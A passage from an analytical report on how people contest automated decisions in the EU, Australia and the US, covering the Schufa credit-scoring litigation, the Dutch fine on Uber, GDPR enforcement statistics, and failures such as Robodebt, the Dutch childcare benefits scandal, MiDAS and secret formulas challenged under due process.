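Schufa nevertheless won all four appeals. The cases went back to Dresden, where the judges must establish whether each score had an effect. The claimants also have to rewrite their requests, because the federal court found it too vague to ask for the criteria that influence a score "most strongly". That is a little harsh on people who are asking because they don't know how the score works.

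Schufa says that it calculates its "base score" only to inform the person concerned and doesn't send it to lenders. If that is true, the GDPR doesn't require Schufa to explain the score. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) criticises the rulings and warns against dismissing them as outdated just because Schufa is replacing its old model. The criticism is a good one, since a person who could understand a low score before applying for a mortgage might correct it in time.

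The court also held that people have no right under the GDPR to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is. This limits the use of individual access as oversight. A borrower may find out that a short credit history lowered their score, but they can't use their right of access to demand evidence that people with short histories default more often.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) also requires an actual effect. The case began in April 2021, when a man asked a credit bureau for his data. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. The data protection authority and a lower court both found that the bureau owed him information about the logic of its scoring. The bureau objected that it couldn't owe an explanation just because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

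In June 2026 the supreme court annulled the lower court's judgment, leaving the question unresolved more than five years after the man's request. The lower court had found that the score was generally a decisive factor in the mail-order company's dealings with customers, but it had not found that the company had made any particular decision about him. The German presumption might not have helped him either, because it requires an adverse decision.

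There is a reasonable argument for requiring people to prove that a score was used before they can get an explanation, because Article 22 protects people from decisions, and a score that nobody used has not led to one. But people often ask for an explanation to find out whether the score was used, so the requirement protects the organisations that disclose the least.

The German legislature changed the law on scoring with § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which came into force on 20 November 2026. It presented the change as a way of implementing the CJEU's case law. The provision creates another exception to the ban in Article 22, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities. Companies still need a separate legal basis for processing the data. The authorities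 also want them to consider the legislature's restrictions on scoring when no automated decision is involved.

OQ's victory therefore led to a statute that permits some of the scoring the CJEU had brought under the ban. Article 22's right to contest does not cover decisions that a statute authorises, so a borrower whose refusal falls under § 37a depends on the safeguards in German law.

### Credit checks and the limits of Article 22

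A person can also challenge an automated system without relying on Article 22. In April 2024 a man in Germany asked a Berlin company about a solar installation. The company leased its installations for 20 years or sold them in instalments over up to 25 years, so it wanted to know whether customers could pay. A month later it turned him down because of his Schufa credit score, and he complained to the Berlin data protection authority.

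Article 22 would have been a difficult basis for his complaint, because an internal department made the decision using written guidelines and also considered home ownership and the score of any partner who lived at the property and signed the application. But the company had stated in its privacy notice that it would check a customer's credit only after sending a preliminary plan of the system, and it ran the check earlier. The authority issued a reprimand in May 2025, and the company sued.

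On 28 May 2026 the Berlin administrative court upheld the reprimand. It accepted that the company had a legitimate reason to check credit before sending a technician to inspect a roof. But it found that the early check was not "objectively indispensable" for the contract, since the company used to run the check later. The company couldn't rely on its legitimate interests either, because it hadn't told the customer about them.

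The complainant succeeded without having to prove that software alone had made the decision, which is an advantage of this route. The company received a reprimand. According to PPC Land, the same check would probably have been lawful after the site visit, so the company could correct its notice, run the check later and reject him again for the same reason.

The CJEU's case law is still developing. *Brillen Rottler*, decided in March 2026, concerned abusive access requests, not Article 22, but it matters to challengers because the Commission's plan to lower the standard of proof for refusing requests conflicts with the judgment, according to Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*. An Austrian dispute between a consumer group and an online retailer has also led to a reference to the court on Article 22. Westphal (2025) reports in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that the case could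 affect automated credit checks and the payment options that shops offer online.

In November 2024, a Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions in a case about a customer's unpaid phone bill, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). The customer argued that the AI Act's right to an explanation applies to software that calculates fees automatically. The argument seems weak, since the right covers only listed high-risk systems and billing software is unlikely to be one of them.

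### The litigated cases as evidence

| Case | What the claimants wanted | Time | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ and Schufa | Explanation of a score, erasure of data | 2020 to 2025 | Regulator must make Schufa explain |
| CK and Dun & Bradstreet | Enforcement of an order to explain | In Luxembourg from 2022 to 2025 | CJEU confirmed the right to an explanation |
| Amsterdam appeals (three cases) | Information about decisions and algorithms | About two and a half years | Court granted most requests |
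| Amsterdam default judgment | Reinstatement | Ruling in 2021 | Court ordered reinstatement, with Uber absent |
| Leipzig | A stop to automated scoring | Ruling in 2024 | Claimant won, Schufa announced an appeal |
| Bayreuth | Explanation and damages | Ruling in 2025 | Court ordered an explanation |
| Nuremberg | A stop to automated scoring, among other things | Scores from 2022, ruling in 2025 | Court sided with Schufa |
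| Federal Court of Justice (four cases) | Explanation of scores | Letters from 2023, rulings in 2026 | Dresden must rehear the cases |
| Austrian Supreme Administrative Court | Explanation of a score | 2021 to 2026 | Lower court must decide again |
| Berlin solar company | Action against a credit check | 2024 to 2026 | Reprimand stands |

Eleven of these 15 cases were wholly or mainly about information. Three others challenged the scoring or the credit check itself. Only the Amsterdam default judgment, in which nobody argued Uber's side, reversed decisions about people. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that the court treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions and nullified them.

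The cases were also slow. OQ's took five years, including about two when the Wiesbaden court was waiting for the Court of Justice to rule. The Austrian request has taken longer and is still unresolved. After that long, a refused borrower has usually found the money elsewhere or gone without, and an explanation of a score from 2019 is of little practical use.

The lawsuits were still useful. The CJEU's reading of "decision" applies to every credit bureau in the EU, and the German presumption will help people other than the four claimants. Schufa's new scoring model may partly be a response to years of litigation, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Regulators can also go further than most of these courts did. In 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated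 credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

The cases are, however, a badly skewed sample of automated decisions. Nearly all involve credit-scoring or ride-hailing companies, which make similar decisions about very large numbers of people, so one lawsuit can serve as a test for many others. Someone rejected by a small employer's software is not part of such a large group and may not know that software was involved. The people who sue are also unusual, since few would spend years in court just to get a €10 phone contract. A union backed the Amsterdam drivers, and noyb initiated the complaints against KSV1870.

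Settlements distort the sample further. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 people and they all complain. It quietly corrects 90 of the decisions and fights the ten people who also want to know how its model works, because answering them could affect its whole business. The courts would see ten cases about information and no reversals, even though 90 people had got what they wanted. The courts would see the same ten cases if the company had ignored the other 90 people and those people had given up.

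## What regulators have enforced

Claimants in the court cases often lost because someone else held the records they needed as evidence. A data protection authority can order a company to hand those records over. It can also prohibit a practice and impose a fine, and complaining to it is free. Regulators are therefore well placed to make individual complaints work as oversight.

### The fine on Uber

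On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it had deactivated drivers. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring users' data to the United States, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

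The case covers 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If the software suspected fraud, for instance because a driver seemed to accept trips without intending to complete them, it temporarily deactivated the account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, or permanent deactivation if they persisted. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the AP, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. In the Amsterdam lawsuits, by contrast, the judges had to decide how much Uber's employees had actually contributed to such decisions.

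The AP found two breaches, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 and had not given drivers the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. Neither breach concerns the right to contest. The AP could punish Uber for letting software decide alone without assessing how well it handled drivers' challenges. It is easier for a regulator to establish that a system has no human involved than to judge the quality of human review, which may differ from case to case.

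The GDPR caps a fine of this kind at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The €825 million fine is about 46% of that maximum, and the published summary doesn't divide it between the two breaches. Because the fine was based on turnover in 2025, three years after the conduct ended, it mostly reflects Uber's present size and is a poor measure of what the drivers lost. Uber has grown since 2022, so the delay probably made the fine larger.

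Uber has appealed. It said that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The European Data Protection Board confirms that the violations have stopped. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 people in Europe were deactivated in 2021 because of low ratings.

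The count of 126 drivers covers only one of the years in question. It also leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud, which the AP found unlawful too and which may have affected many more people. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds excessive, but the AP has not published a total, as PPC Land points out, so outsiders can't tell how many drivers the fine covers.

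The AP and Uber contradict each other on permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. However, this is a journalist's paraphrase, and a court would want to see the records.

### Six years from complaint to decision

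The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The LDH added to the complaint in 2021. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers get their data, dates the original complaint to 2019 in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026).

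Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" procedure, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. The AP led the Uber case and started investigating in April 2021, after the CNIL forwarded the complaint, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

The AP dealt with the complaint in parts, and in December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million over transparency. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English and had answered access requests in a form that wasn't easily accessible. The data drivers struggled to get included their routes, their log-in times and customers' comments about them, according to LDH's *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024). A driver would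 need these records to answer an accusation of fraud.

Uber's spokesperson said that in the first decision the AP had found only a few "low impact" issues and had dismissed most of the drivers' claims as unfounded, according to PYMNTS's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. In July 2024 the AP imposed a second fine, of €290 million, because Uber had sent drivers' data outside the EU without sufficient guarantees, as CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) explains. The decision on deactivations came last, on 17 August 2026.

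The drivers waited about six years for a ruling on the decisions that had cut off their income. Uber had stopped the practice about four years before the ruling, so the fine can't have been the reason. The investigation may have been, because it began before the violations ended. But drivers were also suing Uber in Amsterdam at the time, and the EU was preparing its rules on platform work, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

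The complaint was very successful at exposing a problem that affects many people. It was brought by 171 drivers and led a regulator to examine how Uber treated drivers across Europe, which no single driver's appeal to Uber could have done. The drivers needed an association to collect the cases, a specialist group to help extract the data, and an authority that worked on the matter for more than five years, support that someone complaining alone about one refused loan does not have.

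### What the drivers received

The fine goes to the Dutch state. The CNIL informed the complainants of the result, as the GDPR requires, but neither its announcement nor the European Data Protection Board's summary mentions reinstatement or compensation. So far, a driver deactivated in 2019 has only a regulator's finding that Uber acted unlawfully, and Uber's appeal could still overturn it.

PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers, its founder Paul-Olivier Dehaye told Reuters. For many drivers, suing individually would not be worthwhile. A driver who lost €100 a day during a five-day suspension could claim €500, which legal costs would quickly use up. The AP's finding should make such claims easier to argue, but drivers would still have to prove their losses, and Uber would presumably repeat that most suspensions were brief.

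Reports sometimes mention the fine together with a separate lawsuit. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International, an organisation that campaigns for workers' data rights, sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The organisation alleges that Uber's pay-setting system has cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026). The case is about pay and the allocation of work, so winning it would not compensate a French driver for a closed account.

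### Decisions in Hamburg, Vienna and Rome

Other authorities have imposed much smaller fines over automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining why its software had refused credit card applications from several people with good credit. The applicants had asked for reasons, as the law expects of people who contest a decision, but a fine for failing to explain a refusal doesn't overturn it.

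In September 2025, the Austrian authority barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent. The order probably helped the complainant more than a fine would have, but it applied only to that person.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to directly enforcing the right to contest. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, and Deliveroo €2.5 million, over the software that managed their riders. Among other violations, it found that Foodinho had no proper procedure for riders to obtain human intervention and contest the software's decisions, including decisions that shut them out of work.

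In 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the company's system then sent an automatic message closing the rider's account. The second case casts doubt on whether fines deter. By then the company had already given a good deal of attention to lawyers and regulators, but its system could still close an account without anyone noticing that the rider had died.

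These four fines add up to about €10.6 million. The fine on Uber is about 78 times as large, so totals in euros are a very poor measure of how often regulators act.

### How much enforcement there is

In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published a review of more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions under the GDPR, which had by then applied for four years in about 30 countries. Seventy documents would be little more than one per country every two years, and some of them were guidance that decided no case. The review wasn't exhaustive, but there would have been far more documents if authorities had routinely enforced the right to contest automated decisions.

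The review also found that when Article 22 did not apply, authorities often protected people through other parts of the GDPR, such as the rules on fairness and transparency. A count of Article 22 cases therefore misses some relevant enforcement. For example, the first fine from the French drivers' complaint was based on Articles 12 and 13, according to Enforcement Tracker, the law firm CMS's database of GDPR fines.

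The database lists 3,050 fines, 43 of them Dutch. The Uber, Hamburg and Italian decisions include five fines over automated decisions. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be less than 2% of the total. The share is much larger by value. Regulators had announced about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by May 2026, according to PPC Land, and if the Uber fine were added to that sum, it would make up about a tenth of the new total. The Uber fine also equals about 72% of the €1,145,760,374 that authorities imposed in all of 2025, a figure PPC Land takes from the European Data Protection Board's annual report.

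Regulators don't collect every fine they announce. A May 2026 analysis, which PPC Land also cites, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion had been annulled or was under legal challenge. With Uber's fine added, the share would be about 46%. Courts have overturned some large fines for reasons unrelated to whether the company had treated people badly. For example, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, and one in Luxembourg sent a €746 million fine on Amazon back to the regulator.

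The 40% is a share of the money, so a few very large fines can dominate it, and companies have a strong incentive to appeal those. A fine under appeal may well be upheld. But Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, so none of the about €1.125 billion in penalties from the French drivers' complaint is final.

Regulators also have to choose their cases. Between 2018 and 2023 the AP imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases, according to European Data Protection Board statistics quoted by PPC Land. Many complaints are unfounded or minor, and a letter from the regulator can settle some, so the low rate of fines doesn't mean the AP ignored the rest. Still, a company can reasonably assume that any particular complaint is very unlikely to end in a fine.

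Suppose a lender estimates that it has a 1% chance of a €5 million fine for fully automated refusals. The expected cost is €50,000, roughly what it might pay one employee for a year. If proper human review would take ten employees, the lender saves money by breaking the law, and a six-year delay in enforcement increases the saving. Uber is an exception because of its size, its repeated conflicts with the same authority and the number of organised complainants.

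More complaints won't automatically produce more decisions. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that growing numbers of complaints, some of them written with AI, were straining authorities' resources, and it asked for a legal basis for sharing information with regulators in other fields. Besides handling complaints, the AP has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands since 2023 and publishes a report on their risks twice a year, according to CMS.

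Guidance takes fewer resources and can influence many companies at once. The AP argued in a March 2025 draft that a human reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when warranted. In April 2026 it published a 31-page draft on how to explain automated decisions. Such documents are useful to companies that want to comply, but a company that has made the same calculation as the lender can ignore them unless it believes the AP will follow up.

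### Is enforcement waking up?

PPC Land says Article 22 has become an "active enforcement surface" after years of being dormant, citing the Uber fine, the Austrian decision on credit scores, the Wiesbaden court's order on Schufa and the Berlin case about the solar company. Regulators and courts have clearly been more active in the past two years, and the Court of Justice's broad reading of "decision" lets regulators apply Article 22 to more cases.

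However, some of these examples don't support the claim very well. In the Schufa case, a borrower had to sue a reluctant regulator to make it act, and the Berlin reprimand was about the timing of a credit check. The Uber fine was announced recently, but it is for conduct that ended in 2022 and follows from a complaint made in 2020.

A few large cases may instead make a rarely enforced right look more effective than it is, and this explanation fits the numbers better. Fines over automated decisions are still a tiny part of the total, most of the money comes from one company, and three of the AP's four fines on Uber arose from the same complaint. Someone who followed only the headlines would greatly overestimate the chance that a regulator will take up a routine refusal by an ordinary company.

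A change in the law could also undo some of the recent progress. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's proposed version of Article 22. This is probably true of the ban, since Uber could have relied on the looser exception for contracts. The AP could still have punished Uber for providing poor information. It would also have had to examine whether drivers could contest a deactivation and get a human to reconsider it, a question it was able to leave aside this time.

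Enforcement is slow, so it is hard to tell yet whether regulators have changed their approach. The Court of Justice gave its first Schufa judgment in December 2023. If a complaint prompted by that judgment took as long as the French drivers' did, the decision would arrive around the end of 2029. A steady number of decisions against medium-sized lenders, insurers and employers, by authorities that have so far taken no action under Article 22, would be a better early sign of change than another huge fine.

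## Large automated failures and what stopped them

People who claim state benefits can usually contest a decision more easily than Uber drivers or borrowers scored by Schufa could, because many countries have tribunals that hear benefit appeals cheaply and can overturn the decision. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all offered such appeals, yet each ran a programme that wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

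### Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The welfare agency Centrelink bases many fortnightly benefits on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. The software spread this pay evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. If they sent nothing, or not enough, the system raised a debt.

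Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half while staying on the employer's books. Averaging the A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the software counts A$13,000 as undeclared income.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement of the class action over the scheme.

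Centrelink had compared its records with tax data since 2001, but if a person couldn't explain a discrepancy, staff used to ask the employer or bank for the actual fortnightly figures. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier. Dropping the check let Centrelink go from about 20,000 potential debts a year to 20,000 a week, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), an account by two of the lawyers who challenged the scheme. Only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review, and many people who obtained one found that the reviewer had repeated the income averaging that produced the debt.

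People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of Centrelink. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was unlawful. Carney had put legal questions to the responsible department and invited it to the hearing. It didn't attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech by Kyrou, then the tribunal's president.

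Carney's ruling was one of many. Kyrou, drawing on the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* includes a minister's answer in parliament that gives the number of adverse decisions as 424. On Kyrou's figures, the department lost about 79% of the decisions on this point, but there was only one adverse decision for every thousand people it pursued.

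The department's lawyers found no legal error in Carney's ruling, so they did not appeal. The department kept averaging, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected the method, and didn't mention the ruling in later cases. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so the next person to appeal would not have known about them. A further appeal by the department would usually have led to a published decision. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to appeal, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, concluded that the government "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

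Part of the failure seems to have been disorganisation. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read the key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but somebody could have read the decisions in which the tribunal called a national programme unlawful. According to Kyrou, nobody told the head of the department about the adverse rulings, although the law required the head to take relevant ones into account.

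### The test cases of 2019

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid filed a case in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton, whom Centrelink had told to repay A$3,725. Within a week of the filing, Centrelink reduced the debt to A$603. It later recalculated the debt without averaging and found that she owed nothing. The government then argued that without a debt the court had nothing left to decide.

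Reducing Masterton's debt to zero was a good result for Masterton, but it could have prevented a ruling that applied to everybody else. The government had done the same on 76 other occasions when people went to court, according to a parliamentary answer in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*. The answer, which came from political opponents of the government that had run the scheme, also quoted legal advice that Masterton had "good prospects of succeeding".

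The lawyers filed a second case in June 2019, for Deanna Amato. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, and she discovered the debt only when the agency took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). Averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question. After she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer for payslips, which it could have done before taking the money, and reduced the debt from around A$3,000 to A$1.48.

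The government again corrected the debt, but the second case still had an effect beyond that one debt. Amato's lawyers filed their legal arguments on 11 November. Eight days later the media reported that the department would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. On 27 November the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. The declaration came more than four years after the scheme began and two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

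Amato received A$92 in interest, but the consequences for others were far larger. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund every debt based on averaging. The refunds came to A$746 million, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The class action added A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

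Only people who registered can share in the new money. About 116,000 had done so by March 2026, whereas the first settlement, which did not require registration, was to compensate about 394,000. The gap suggests that requiring even a single form excludes many of the people wronged, though some with small claims may have decided that registering wasn't worth the trouble.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

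The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018 one of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

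The tax administration used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but a legal rule caused most of the harm. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share lost the entire benefit for the year. For example, a parent who received €8,000 and could document only €1,500 of a €2,000 contribution had to repay all €8,000 rather than an amount proportional to the missing €500. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The tax administration also refused a normal payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

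Dutch parents could appeal to independent courts, but the courts made the problem worse. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that the law required the tax administration to claim back the full childcare allowance. Lower courts mostly followed this reading, so a parent with a small gap in the paperwork could appeal to the highest court and still have to repay the full allowance. The Council of State abandoned the reading in October 2019 and acknowledged in 2021 that it had kept to it for too long.

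Others had objected earlier. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax administration's treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014, before properly investigating them. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly in that investigation and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the case until a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. The inquiry blamed ministers, parliament, officials and the courts, and the government resigned a month later.

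The compensation scheme covers benefits from 2005 to 2019 and has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Article 22 of the GDPR would have done little for most of them, because officials took part in the decisions. The software exposed some groups of parents to a harsh rule much more often than others.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. It used a shortcut much like Robodebt's. It spread a person's earnings over a three-month period, so someone who worked for part of it and truthfully reported no income for the other weeks could appear to have committed fraud.

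The system then sent an online questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Many people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. The system found anyone who did not answer within ten days guilty of fraud. They had to repay the benefit with a penalty of up to four times its value, plus interest. They had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

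The agency later reviewed its own decisions. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The error rate was much lower when employees were involved, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, a 44% error rate suggests that their review was not careful.

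People who appealed in time often won, but each win cleared only that person and didn't change the program. In April 2015 several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that August, 22 months after the system started, and agreed in a 2017 settlement to review past findings and refund people. A separate class action for damages took much longer. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

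### What due process requires

The US Constitution forbids the state to take away a person's property without "due process of law". Courts have held that property includes benefits a person already receives and a public job that the employer can end only for good cause. To decide how much procedure the state must give someone, courts use a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

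A court applying this test considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much that risk would fall with extra procedure. It weighs these against the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. Suppose a phone call to an employer costs $50 and lowers the chance of wrongly taking $3,000 from someone from 20% to 5%. The call prevents an expected loss of $450, so the state should make it. Judges don't literally do this calculation, and nobody can put a proper price on being able to live at home instead of in an institution.

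The test can also favour the government. George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before his disability benefits were stopped, and lost. The court reasoned that a hearing afterwards was enough, even though it could take more than a year, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need and the decisions rested on fairly reliable medical reports. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, and the reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions one counted.

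The *Mathews* test is useful against automated systems because courts applying it consider how a procedure works across cases. A claimant can argue that the procedure itself produces too many mistakes, and a court that agrees can order the agency to change it for everyone.

### Houston's teachers and disability care

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved their pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions to dismiss teachers, but SAS kept the formula secret. In 2014 a group of teachers and their union sued. Their experts concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores (Katyal, 2022, *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*).

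The district admitted that scores could contain mistakes but would not correct them promptly. Each score depended on the others, so correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and might have changed other teachers' scores. An individual appeal was therefore unlikely to succeed, even if the teacher had found the error.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The judge relied mainly on an older rule that public employees who are dismissed must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error. The *Mathews* factors support the same result, since a teacher's job was at stake and nobody outside the company could check the score. The judge wrote that if a policy of using secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". Katyal describes the decision as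 a ruling against the software, which slightly overstates it because there was never a trial. The case settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

The Idaho case led to a fuller decision. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for their care. In 2011 a new formula cut many of these budgets, some severely. The notices did not explain the cuts, and the state said the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued in 2012 on behalf of what became a class of about 4,000 people, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

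Disclosure allowed the plaintiffs to attack the formula itself. The state had discarded about two thirds of the records it meant to base the formula on because they contained errors or gaps. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process. A person appealing their own budget could have shown that they needed more care, but would have had no practical way to find out what was wrong with the data.

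Katyal describes a similar case in West Virginia, where a proprietary algorithm cut a 27-year-old woman's annual Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000. The court objected that the state had given no individual reasons and no information about the factors involved.

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people should get. A lawsuit revealed that the software failed to account properly for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. A state judge struck down the system in 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change. A state could cure that defect by giving proper notice, without correcting the algorithm.

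| Programme | People affected | Duration | What individual appeals achieved | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | July 2015 to November 2019 | Hundreds of wins that the department ignored | A test case, with a class action starting |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognised | 2005 to 2019 | Mostly losses until 2019 | Press and parliament, then a change in case law |
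| MiDAS | About 44,000 false findings | October 2013 to August 2015 | Corrections for those who appealed in time | A federal lawsuit |
| Houston | The district's teachers | Lawsuit from 2014 to 2017 | No prompt correction of scores | A settlement |
| Idaho | About 4,000 in the class | 2011 to 2016 | Changes to single budgets at most | A class action |

### Why individual wins did not spread

In the three benefits programmes, the authority left people to disprove its claim. This was unfair to them, and it also removed a limit on the number of claims. As long as Centrelink's staff had to contact an employer about a disputed case, the agency could raise only as many debts as they could check. Applicants for a benefit normally have to prove that they qualify, which is reasonable when the evidence is recent. Robodebt, however, went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission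 into the Robodebt Scheme. People didn't always have payslips that old. In the American cases about secret formulas, teachers and disabled people faced a different obstacle, because they couldn't disprove a number without knowing how the state had calculated it.

Decisions in all three benefits programmes also took effect before anyone had reviewed them. Delay therefore did little harm to the authority but harmed the person, who might have to pay money they didn't owe to keep a debt collector away. In Idaho, though, the court ordered the state early in the case to restore earlier budgets while the lawsuit continued, which protected people during the years it took. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this.

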